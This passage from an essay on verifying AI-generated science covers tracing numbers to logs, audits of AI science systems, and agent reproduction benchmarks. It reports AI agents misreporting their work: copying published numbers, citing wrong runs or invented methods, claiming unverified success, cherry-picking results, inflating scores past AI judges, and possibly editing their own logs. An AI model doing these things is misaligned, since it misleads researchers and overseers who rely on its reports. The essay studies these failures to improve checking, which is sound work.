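Complete verification is a lot of work, so it makes more sense for code that thousands of papers share, such as a statistics package. For a script that will run once, producing a certificate for the result or having a second script written independently is usually a better use of time.

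### Libraries, cost and idealised axioms

Missing libraries are the most immediate obstacle. Meadows and colleagues attribute much of the drift in FormalPhysics to Mathlib's lack of support for vector calculus and Dirac notation, the usual way to write quantum states. This should improve, because once someone has defined a quantum state well, everyone can use the definition. An AI that can look up a good definition should also be less likely to replace a vector with a number.

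A good library makes assumptions easier to state, but it doesn't make them true. In statistics, a theorem can guarantee that a 95% confidence interval contains the true average in 95% of repeated samples if the observations are independent and normally distributed. In economics, a theorem can guarantee that a market has an equilibrium if people's preferences meet certain conditions. In machine learning, a theorem can limit how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data if both come from the same source. Scientists who dispute such a result usually dispute whether its conditions hold, and formalising the theorem shows them exactly what those conditions are.

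Cost is becoming a weaker objection to formal methods. Ax-Prover cost about $4 per problem in 2025, and FormalPhysics about 25 cents, though the latter figure almost certainly excludes a month of a physicist's wages. AI keeps making proofs cheaper to write, but someone still has to read the definitions. Meadows and colleagues expect that a group of experts could formalise thousands of results in about a month, but most of the quantum mechanics proofs in their own dataset still had the wrong objects in them after a physicist's review.

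Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert, raise a deeper objection in their review *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. They argue that the approach that works for mathematics can't be applied broadly to science because the natural sciences have no agreed axioms, and quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity contradict each other.

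This is a persuasive argument against one formal system for all of science, but a single derivation doesn't need such a system. Deriving Kepler's law takes six short axioms, and physicists who disagree about quantum gravity can all accept that the law follows from them. The objection is stronger outside physics. As Cornelio and colleagues note in the review, theories in biology are often less formal and depend more on context. A biologist might have to invent axioms for a particular derivation, and an AI could easily choose ones that give the desired conclusion.

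A checker should examine the axioms before the proof and try to derive `False` from them alone, as when auditing a formal statement. If measured values satisfy all the axioms at once, at least approximately, that is some evidence that the axioms are compatible.

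## Tracing reported numbers to code, logs and data

Most of the numbers in a paper by an AI science system come from running code. Before rerunning that code, a checker should find out which run produced each number and whether the code does what the paper describes. This mostly means reading existing files, while a rerun can take days of computing. If the code runs a different experiment from the one described, a rerun will still reproduce the reported number, which can falsely reassure the checker.

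The invented abstract about school outbreaks says that doubling the ventilation rate in a simulated school of 1,000 pupils cut peak infections by 31%. Suppose the results file contains these rows:

| Run | Pupils | Ventilation | Masks | Cut in peak infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,000 | Doubled | No | 22% |
| 15 | 1,000 | Doubled | Yes | 31% |
| 16 | 1,000 | Tripled | No | 34% |
| 17 | 500 | Doubled | No | 26% |

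The 31% came from run 15, in which the pupils also wore masks. The sentence describes run 14, so the correct figure is 22%. Someone checking the claim by repeating run 15 would get 31% again and might record it as reproduced. If they repeated run 14 instead, they would get 22% and might spend a day looking for a difference in software versions or random seeds.

A paper can also describe a method that never ran. *ScientistOne* gives the example of an AI-written paper on scheduling database transactions, which described an algorithm called STAR that used a compact encoding of conflicts and a fast estimate of each schedule's cost. The submitted code had neither and ran the full simulator at every step. The code's score on a rerun was still within about 3% of the reported one, so a checker who looked only at the score would have had little reason to open the code.

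### The procedure

1. List every number, method description and citation in the paper, including those in tables and captions.
2. Link each number to a file, a run and a line. Note the dataset, the method, the measure, and whether the value is an average or comes from a single run.
3. Compare the described method with the code that produced the numbers, and the described settings with the logs.
4. Confirm that each cited work exists, then read enough of it to see whether it supports the sentence.
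5. Record what can't be traced, and where you looked.

*Paper Pilot* (2026) distinguishes between evidence in the literature, which supports claims about earlier work, and evidence in the system's own files, which supports its new results. A citation can show that other people use a certain test, but not that the new method scored 94% on it. Verifying a comparison such as "5% better than the baseline" requires tracing both the new result and the baseline, then checking the arithmetic.

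### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Into the Unknown* is a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 resulting papers on research integrity. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the agents' files to see whether the low pass rate meant that the agents had made up their results.

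They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. The files supported 158 of them. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only six weren't there at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong source. These are some of the mistakes they found:

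| What the paper reported | What the value was |
|---|---|
| A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from another run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity |
| An average over three random seeds | The result for one seed |
| A multiplier of 1.57 | The time one step took, in seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

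The AI judge's own records show the same pattern. Papers failed 52% of its checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of its checks on whether numbers were traceable, but only 1% of its checks for results written directly into the code. In one typical failure, the paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

This is only one benchmark, and the two people who labelled the numbers were on the research team. Still, the results suggest that a checker who looks only for invented data will miss most unsupported numbers.

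### Why finding the value isn't enough

An automatic search of the results files for each reported value misses misattributed numbers, because those numbers do appear in the files. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, the search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also accepted 88% of the values they had deliberately made wrong.

That last figure is less surprising given how many numbers an experiment produces. If the files contain 2,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an invented number with three decimal places has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>) of matching at least one of them.

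Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also compares words. Each value in a results file has some kind of label, such as a column heading or the rest of a log line. Write *C* for the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and *E* for the words in the label and the file's path. The score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|),

where the bars count the words in a set. Suppose *C* has nine words and *E* has four. If they share three words, the score is 3/(√10 × √9), or 0.32. If they share only one, it is 1/(√12 × √9), or 0.10, which is below the required 0.12.

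The checker then tries ten slightly different values, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the original value only if that value scores higher than all ten. This guards against files with so many similar results that almost any value would match a plausible label.

On papers set aside for the final test, 27 of the 29 numbers it certified were traceable, a precision of 95% after adjusting for the sampling. It certified only 34% of the traceable numbers (its recall). Across all the labelled data, 78 of the 85 certified numbers were traceable.

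The checker could still make the mistake in the ventilation example. The label for run 15 shares several words with the sentence about ventilation, which doesn't mention masks, so the extra condition barely affects the score. For a paper's main results, a person should check the run's settings even after the software has certified the number.

A language model given the same evidence made different errors. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers across all the labelled data, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the word-matching checker. Of the numbers not used for tuning, the two methods agreed in accepting 52, and 51 of those acceptances were correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the strict checker certify what it can and using the language model to sort the rest for human review.

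### An untraced number may be correct

In the final test, the strict checker did not certify 31 of the reported results, although 19 of them were traceable. In some cases, the sentence listed several results, so the words around each number did not closely match any one label. In others, the checker selected a log line instead of the correct entry.

A number that isn't in any file can also have an innocent explanation. Some of the six missing values came from earlier papers, and others were probably calculated during writing and never saved. For example, the files might contain errors of 0.20 and 0.15 but not the 25% reduction correctly calculated from them.

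An untraced number is "unverified", as Yue and colleagues use the term. That isn't evidence of fabrication, but readers shouldn't rely on the number until someone finds its source or repeats the calculation.

The benchmark's AI judge rated both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 highly for integrity, but the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and only 14% in Opus 5.5's. The Astra average comes from only four papers. Although the checker certified few of Opus 5.5's numbers, 99% of them were somewhere in its files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge looked at a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 usually got right, while many of its other numbers were harder to trace.

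The pass rate also depends on which model does the judging. When the researchers had Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra itself, had passed six of the same 30. Both judges still put OpenAI's agents first.

### An audit of 75 papers

*ScientistOne*, a paper from a Google Cloud team, audits papers by five AI science systems, including the team's own, also called ScientistOne. The systems worked on five optimisation problems from computing, such as how to distribute AI models across processors. Each system wrote three papers per problem, and all five used the same underlying language model.

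The team applied four checks:

- *Scores.* Rerun the submitted code and compare the result with the paper, allowing a difference of 1%, or more if the scoring program itself varied.
- *Rules.* Have several AI judges look for code that breaks the task's rules, for example by exploiting the scoring program.
- *References.* Look up every cited work in academic databases.
- *Methods.* Have AI judges compare the described method with the code.

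People confirmed every failure on the first three checks and a sample of the judgements on methods. The score check left out one problem because its scores depend on hardware speed.

| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke the rules | Nonexistent references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
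| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

A good result on one check is weak evidence of good results on the others. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores were correct, but about a fifth of its references didn't exist. The AI Scientist cited real references but reported unreliable scores.

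Four of The AI Scientist's seven wrong scores came from the wrong run. The model that wrote the papers received summaries of every stage of the research, and in these four it reported a score from a run whose code the system did not submit. One paper reported 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation run on a changed version of the method. The submitted code improved on the published human score of 21.89 by 4%, while the reported score implied a 16% improvement. In another of the four papers, the reported score was lower than the true one.

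AutoResearchClaw scored low for methods because its writing agent never saw how the final code worked and instead described an algorithm based on notes about the experiment. STAR was one of the algorithms it invented. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. That number was a real internal measurement, and the paper gave a consistent account based on it.

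ScientistOne did best, but its developers designed the audit and adapted the other systems to the tasks. They warn that The AI Scientist was a poor fit for these problems, so its results on rules and methods are hard to compare with those of the other systems.

The audit also missed some faults. The team found the same trick for inflating a score in papers by three systems, including ScientistOne, but a majority of the AI judges flagged it only in AI-Researcher's paper. The table's zero for ScientistOne is therefore an undercount. The reference check established only that cited works exist, not that they support the sentences citing them.

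ScientistOne's record is probably better partly because it attaches a log line to each sentence that contains a number, and a program then compares the number with the log line. In the 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as treating the "80" in "80GB" as a result. The comparison allows a difference of 5%, which is loose for many scientific results. It also doesn't establish that the log line comes from the right experiment, so if the writer had linked the 31% to run 15, it would have passed the check.

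### Reviewers with access to the files

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit by people. The FARS system had produced 166 papers on AI. The team recruited volunteers with peer-review experience, gave them each paper's code, logs and raw output, and asked them to look for eight kinds of integrity failure. The volunteers produced 282 usable reviews of 140 papers.

Reviewers formally recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 papers. More reviews, 44.0%, described at least one of the eight failures in their text. The researchers used a language model to sort these descriptions.

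| Failure | Reviews that described it | Of those, reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Internal contradictions | 37 | 19 |
| Problems with language or reasoning | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or unverifiable results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

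One review can appear in several rows, and the violation it recorded may concern a different failure from the one in a given row. Even so, reviewers clearly treated an invented method as more serious than a poor experiment. The misattribution study is a reason for some caution about the row for fabricated results, because a reviewer who doesn't find a real number from the wrong run can mistake it for an invented one.

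Tang and colleagues show that experienced reviewers find a lot of problems when they have the files. They also conclude that such reviewers reliably catch the gravest failures, but the study can't establish this because nobody knew in advance how many failures the papers contained.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah) used a controlled test to measure how much logs and code help an auditor find faults in AI-run research. Two AI science systems worked on an invented task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither could have memorised the answer. An AI auditor then looked for four faults: a biased choice of benchmark, leaks of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and selective reporting. Its verdict was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. *Winning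 Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 version of the same work with figures of 53.7% and 81.5%.

The files make a large difference on either set of figures. Some faults can't be detected from the paper's text. For example, both systems sometimes created their own dataset, or used only part of the one they were given, without saying so. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. This seems a modest request, since the system has to produce both anyway, and it would help both human and AI reviewers.

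### Records to keep

An AI agent can report that it has finished a task without leaving a record of the work. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave an agent eight machine learning tasks and told it to reflect on and criticise its own work. The agent claimed success on all eight, but Chen could verify none of them. The agent didn't have to save evidence, so it may have done some of the work even though nobody could confirm it.

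Chen then added a check after each run for a run number, a "finished" status and the required files. Two of the eight tasks failed. The full system, EviBound, also checked before each run that the task specified what evidence it would produce. It verified seven tasks and blocked one that was badly specified.

One person designed and ran these eight tasks, so the exact rates mean little. EviBound also confirms only that files exist and, if the task asks for it, that a value falls within a range. In Chen's example, any validation loss between 0 and 5 would pass, whatever the paper reported.

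A more useful record connects each number, plot and table to its origin. *Paper Pilot* lists the minimum contents of such a record: the version of the code, a hash of the data, the random seed, the software environment, the logs and the outputs. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the data.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also suggest habits that would prevent many errors. Results files should have descriptive labels, so that a standard deviation isn't mistaken for a mean. The system should insert numbers into the paper directly from those files. It should also save any calculations made during writing, such as percentage improvements, in a script.

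An auditor also needs the runs left out of the paper, because selective reporting can't be detected without them. Ding and colleagues say reviewers should be able to inspect the rule for choosing results and the points where people intervened. FARS kept its hypotheses, plans, code, logs and drafts in a public repository, including those from weak and unsuccessful projects.

These records are safest when the software that runs the experiments writes them where the agent can't edit them. If the agent can change its own logs, it can make a wrong number traceable by adding that number to them.

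## Repeating the analysis with AI agents

A checker who knows which code and data produced a number can try to reproduce it. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files, can now do much of this work. How much readers can learn from a successful attempt depends on how much of the original study the agent reused.

| What the checker does | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
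|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original code on the original data | Missing files, and reported numbers that the code doesn't produce | Mistakes in the code |
| Rebuilds the analysis from the raw data, with the original code for reference | Mistakes in cleaning or merging the data | Bad choices carried over from the original code |
| Re-implements the analysis from the paper's description, without the code | Steps that the paper omits or misdescribes | Bad data, or a flaw in the described design |
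| Applies the analysis to new data | A result that arose by chance or holds only in the original sample | A bias that both samples share |
| Repeats the physical experiment | Contamination, faulty instruments and laboratory conditions that the paper doesn't mention | A wrong explanation of a real effect |

The first three checks are forms of reproduction, and the last two are forms of replication. Suppose a paper claims that schools with mechanical ventilation recorded fewer sick days. A rerun could confirm that the script gives p = 0.02. Rebuilding the analysis from the attendance records might reveal that the script counted school trips as sick days. Data from other schools could show that the pattern was a coincidence. But if richer schools everywhere have both better ventilation and healthier pupils, the new data would have the same bias.

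For checks further down the table, a pass is stronger evidence but a failure is harder to explain. If rerunning the original code doesn't reproduce the reported number, something is wrong with the code, the files or the paper. If a new experiment gives a different answer, the original could be wrong, the new one could be wrong, or the conditions could have differed. It therefore makes sense to start with a rerun, even when the checker plans stronger checks as well.

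### Setting the target and the tolerance

Before the agent starts, the checker should write down which numbers the agent has to reproduce and how closely. A rerun with the same software and random seeds should normally match every printed digit. For anything else, the checker has to choose a tolerance.

Suppose the school paper reports that pupils in ventilated schools had 1.2 fewer sick days a year, with a standard error of 0.5. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples of schools. The effect is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 standard errors from zero, which gives p ≈ 0.02. An agent then re-implements the analysis on the same data and gets 0.9 fewer days.

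*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that give different results in this case. One is whether the new estimate differs from the original by no more than 1.96 times the original standard error. The difference of 0.3 days is only 0.6 standard errors, so the agent passes easily. The other grades the percentage difference, with an A for up to 2%, a B for up to 20% and a C for up to 40%. The agent is 25% off and gets a C. If the standard error is still 0.5, the p-value also rises to 0.07, so the original paper's claim of a significant effect would no longer hold. The checker has to decide in advance whether the aim is to reproduce the size of the effect or its significance.

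The two estimates come from the same pupils, so the difference between them can't be due to sampling. The agent did something differently, perhaps in how it handled missing records. Passing the 1.96 test means the difference is small compared with the uncertainty the paper reported, but it doesn't mean the agent used the same method.

New data call for another test, because both estimates now vary by chance. Suppose a study of 60 other schools finds 0.3 fewer sick days, with a standard error of 0.4. If the samples are independent, the difference divided by its standard error is

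*z* = (1.2 − 0.3) / √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.9/0.64 = 1.41,

which gives p ≈ 0.16. The two estimates don't differ significantly. But the new estimate doesn't differ significantly from zero either (0.3/0.4 = 0.75, p ≈ 0.45). Under the rule that Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, apply, a replication has to find a significant effect in the same direction, so this one would fail.

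These verdicts are compatible because the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the difference between the studies runs from −0.4 to 2.2 days, so the effect could be the same in both studies or absent from the new schools. A study this precise would find a significant effect about 85% of the time if the true effect were 1.2 days, but only about 32% of the time if it were 0.6 days. Published effects are often too large because significant results are easier to publish, so a replication should be big enough to detect a smaller effect than the one in the paper.

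### Keeping the answer away from the agent

An agent that can see the published number may copy it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In each task, the agent should obtain a result by running the original paper's code. Ten tasks had missing data or code, and the right answer for those was that the result couldn't be reproduced.

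The researchers tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When the agents had only the code and data, both recognised every impossible task. When they also had the paper, Claude Code got only 63% of these tasks right and Codex 90%. On the tasks they got wrong, the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. A researcher could easily write such an instruction in good faith. With this prompt, accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The researchers attribute the errors to the prompt, but the agents also had the paper in this test. Claude Code had scored slightly lower with the paper and an ordinary prompt, so only Codex's result suggests that the wording reduced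 accuracy further. The percentages are uncertain because there were only ten tasks, with three runs of each.

It is better to give the agent the paper's method without the results. The full paper does help with the tasks that can be done, and Codex failed to produce an answer in 18% of all tasks without it and 12% with it. But an agent that can see the results may copy them. In the system that Kohler and colleagues built, one language model extracts a description of the methods and copies the layout of each results table with the numbers left blank. Another agent receives only the description, the blank tables and the data. Software then searches that agent's logs for forbidden files and websites, and its code for results typed in as plain numbers. In early versions of the system, agents that could see the results often copied them.

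An agent can also use a paper's title and authors' names to find its results without repeating the analysis. On 28 social science papers from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see this information. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed it, the scores fell to 89% and 77%. This should be less of a problem for new papers by AI science systems, since their results are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but an agent with internet access could still look them up.

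### Several attempts, and what a mismatch means

Agents don't always give the same answer twice. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 papers. For more than 80% of the tables, the grades differed by at most one step. But when they compared pairs of estimates of the same coefficient from different runs, 25% to 32% of the pairs were more than 1.96 standard errors apart. A mismatch from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the paper.

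Repeated runs of one model can also make the same mistake. One paper in the study didn't explain how its data recorded party membership. Claude Code used 100 as the code for Democrats, while GPT-5.4 used 200, which was correct. Three runs of Claude Code might well have all used 100. Using different models is better, and so is reporting every attempt, because keeping only the one closest to the published number would be a form of p-hacking.

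When attempts disagree with the paper, the checker can look for the cause in this order:

1. *Rerun the original code.* If it doesn't give the published number, look for a reporting error, a missing file or a change in software.
2. *Compare the two programs.* If the original code gives the number, find the step where the agent's code departs from it. If the agent ignored the paper's description, the agent failed. If the description allows both versions, the paper is underspecified.
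3. *Correct any error in the original.* If the original code contains a mistake or contradicts the described method, fix it and see whether the claim survives. The mismatch counts against the claim only if the corrected analysis no longer supports it.

Without the original code, the checker often can't tell an underspecified paper from a false claim, and should record the number as unverified.

Kohler and colleagues had a language model do this kind of comparison. It attributed differences most often to papers that left out or misdescribed something in the code, and second most often to mistakes by the agent. People who audited a sample agreed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful, but they confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about another ten. A language model is evidently useful for finding where two programs diverge, but a person should check its explanation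 before anyone blames the authors.

### Running the authors' code

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on reproduction with and without AI, in which 288 researchers worked in 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a result depends on a particular choice). Human-only teams couldn't use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams weren't allowed to read the paper, code or data, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

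| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 29 of 33 | 30 of 35 | 22 of 35 |

The 37% is now mainly of historical interest because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, with a person carrying files and error messages back and forth. The researchers call the figure a lower bound. The result for major errors is more worrying. AI-assisted teams reproduced the numbers about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many errors that could affect the paper's claims. This difference is statistically significant, though only barely so before adjusting for the teams'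 skills and other factors. A later section considers what this implies for supervision.

The experiment also shows that a successful rerun is weak evidence that an analysis is correct. The organisers chose papers whose code they knew contained errors, and human-only teams still reproduced the results 94% of the time. Teams could get the published numbers without fixing the errors, because the errors had helped to produce those numbers. Across all three groups, teams missed an average of 85% of the known errors.

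Agents have since become much better at getting code to run. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of tasks correctly, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1%. A paper counted as reproduced only if the agent got all its tasks right. Claude Code reproduced 78.0% of papers and Codex 35.8%. Much of the gap arose because many scripts referred to folders on the authors' computers or needed packages that weren't installed. Claude Code always got these scripts to run, while Codex often gave up.

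Memorisation probably doesn't explain these scores. Claude Code did as well on papers published after its training data ended as on earlier ones, and it could fully identify only 11% of the papers from the anonymised files.

Alizadeh and colleagues wanted to measure the agents rather than the papers, so apart from the ten impossible tasks, they kept only results that came out the same in three runs by hand. These percentages therefore don't estimate how many social science papers are reproducible. The papers also came mainly from leading journals, and failures would probably be more common with less carefully prepared code. AI science systems may prepare code better or worse than people do, but Ding and colleagues found that most don't release their random seeds or execution traces.

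When CORE-Bench, an earlier benchmark, appeared in 2024, the best agent scored 19% on its hardest tasks, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench took its papers from a platform where projects were already set up to run, which made them unusually easy to reproduce. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) asked agents to judge whether 112 social science papers were reproducible, and the best agent was right 36.6% of the time.

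### Working from the paper alone

Re-implementation does not use the original code, so it avoids any errors in it. Kohler and colleagues tested it on 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already reproduced. The best system, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source coding tool OpenCode, got the sign of a coefficient right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". Over 80% of its estimates were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones.

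These figures leave out coefficients that the agent never produced. It produced about 86% of those it attempted, so it matched roughly 70% of the total attempted. The surrounding software also made a large difference. In another coding tool, the same GPT-5.4 model got only 75% of signs right. A failed attempt can therefore depend on the agent's tools as much as on the model or the paper.

Since people had already reproduced all 48 papers, a mismatch in this study was almost always a false alarm about the published number. When most published numbers are correct, false alarms can outnumber justified ones. If 50 out of 1,000 published coefficients are wrong, and an agent disagrees with 45 of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones, it will raise 45 justified alarms and 190 false ones. Only about one alarm in five will point to a real error. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to check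 a paper, but not to accuse anyone.

Machine learning papers are harder to repeat in one respect, because the original experiments may have used far more computing power than a checker has. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a collection of 310 tasks designed around this problem. What the paper calls replication is mostly re-implementation. Each task gives an agent a paper with one results figure removed, and the agent has 60 minutes and part of one graphics processor to recreate the figure. If the full experiment won't fit within those limits, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version.

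The team also trained an agent, Faraday, on 242 of these tasks. Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, which writes the code. An AI judge scored each attempt on how well the figure matched, whether the figure supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment was faithful, how the agent used its budget, and whether the agent cheated. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the tasks it had trained on, and on 60% of the 68 test tasks, which came from other sciences. On the test tasks, it scored on average 6% higher than Claude and 8% higher than GPT-5.5.

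The scores depend heavily on the judge, which also supplied the training signal. Falck and colleagues compared its rankings with those of experts on tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed most. The agreement was only 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But agreement between two experts was only 0.30, so people don't have a clear shared standard either. In another test, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. The team had picked cases where the judge strongly favoured Faraday, so this doesn't show that experts would prefer it in general.

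Examples from the attempts are more useful to a checker than the average scores. One figure measured whether an agent called Voyager could solve new tasks with skills it had learned by exploring. In its best attempt, Claude supplied a ready-made library of skills for solving the target tasks, which could produce a convincing figure without testing whether Voyager learns anything. Faraday ran a separate learning phase first. In another case, GPT-5.5, used alone, steered a neural network towards the desired behaviour and then selected a moment in training when the result looked right.

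An agent can recreate a figure without repeating the experiment behind it, so the checker has to trace the new result to its code, just as with the original. A replication can also fail when the original claim is true. If time limits force the agent to use a smaller model, an effect that appears only in large models may be absent. A failure at reduced scale is evidence against the claim only if the effect should also appear at that scale.

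### New data and new studies

To replicate a claim, someone first has to find or collect new data, and agents currently struggle with this step. Nguyen and colleagues used 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data, following plans written in advance. Twenty of the claims had passed and 19 had failed. When the researchers supplied the new data and the replication code, an agent using GPT-5 reached the same conclusion as the human team for 77% of the claims. It disagreed on the other nine, but did clearly better than the 51% it would have got by always answering "passed".

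The agent did much worse at finding data. For claims that people had tested with data available online, it found at least one of the required sources in 63% of cases but all of them in only 16%. Strict marking may explain part of this, since a dataset that the human team hadn't used counted as wrong even if it was suitable. GPT-5 is also an old model by now. For about half of the 39 claims, though, people had to run a new experiment to collect the data, so a better search wouldn't have helped.

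Nguyen and colleagues also found that code can run without errors and still give wrong results. Some agents translated the original code into Python, which made it more likely to run but sometimes changed the numbers. The agent then drew a conclusion from the wrong result.

Replication also takes judgement about which data would be a fair test and how much would be enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, although they didn't ask agents to repeat a known result. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

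The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets that the agents had assembled by hand or generated artificially. They then presented these weak negative results as real findings. Each agent used less than half of its credit. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of running a better experiment. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

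Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the way the agents failed matters for replication, because an agent that tests a true claim on a tiny dataset will often find nothing, and if it reports this confidently, readers may think it has refuted the claim. Setting the sample size before the agent starts would prevent this. In the school example, the plan could require a standard error small enough to detect an effect of 0.6 days, and treat a less precise null result as inconclusive.

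### Laboratory experiments

An agent can plan a laboratory experiment in minutes, but cells still take days to grow and patients may take years to recover. Someone also has to obtain the materials and keep the instruments working. Automated laboratories can help with the repetitive parts. Ding and colleagues describe several, including a mobile robot that varied ten factors in its experiments in search of better photocatalysts, which are materials that use light to drive chemical reactions.

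Their examples are mostly about discovery, so they are only indirect evidence about replication. In principle, a robot should be good at replication because it can repeat steps precisely and record all of them. Robot Scientist, an older project on yeast genetics, logged its hypotheses and their origins in a form that other programs could read. Such a log would also help a second laboratory find out why its results differed.

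A-Lab shows why repeating the steps isn't enough. This automated laboratory reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. If it hadn't, the same robot could repeat the synthesis perfectly and misidentify the product again. To test the claim, someone would have to examine the samples with a different method or have independent experts interpret the measurements. Either check is much cheaper than building a second laboratory and addresses the part of the claim that is in doubt.

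### Reproduction as a routine service

Having people reproduce the results of every paper is too expensive. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study across ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose that journals run automated checks on every submission. One agent would extract the paper's results, another would run the code, a third would look for coding errors and odd data, and a fourth would try robustness checks. Each part of the analysis would receive a green, amber or red badge, and readers could see the results of the checks if the journal published the paper.

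They ask the US National Science Foundation for a three-year pilot costing $10 million, which would start with 50 journals and verify 15,000 papers by the third year. That comes to about $670 per paper, more than the $365 average for human reproduction and slightly less than the American Economic Association's $750. But the total includes building the system, so each additional paper should cost far less. Computing costs will vary a lot between fields, since repeating a regression takes seconds and repeating a climate simulation can take weeks.

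The proposal would work best for finding problems before publication, when an author can fix broken code or an old number in a table in an afternoon. Red badges need more care, because if the system wrongly gave one to 5% of 15,000 sound papers, 750 groups of authors would have to defend correct work. Brodeur and Barbarioli also want federal agencies to require badges for grants from the third year, which would make these mistakes more harmful and give authors a reason to write code aimed at passing the agents' checks.

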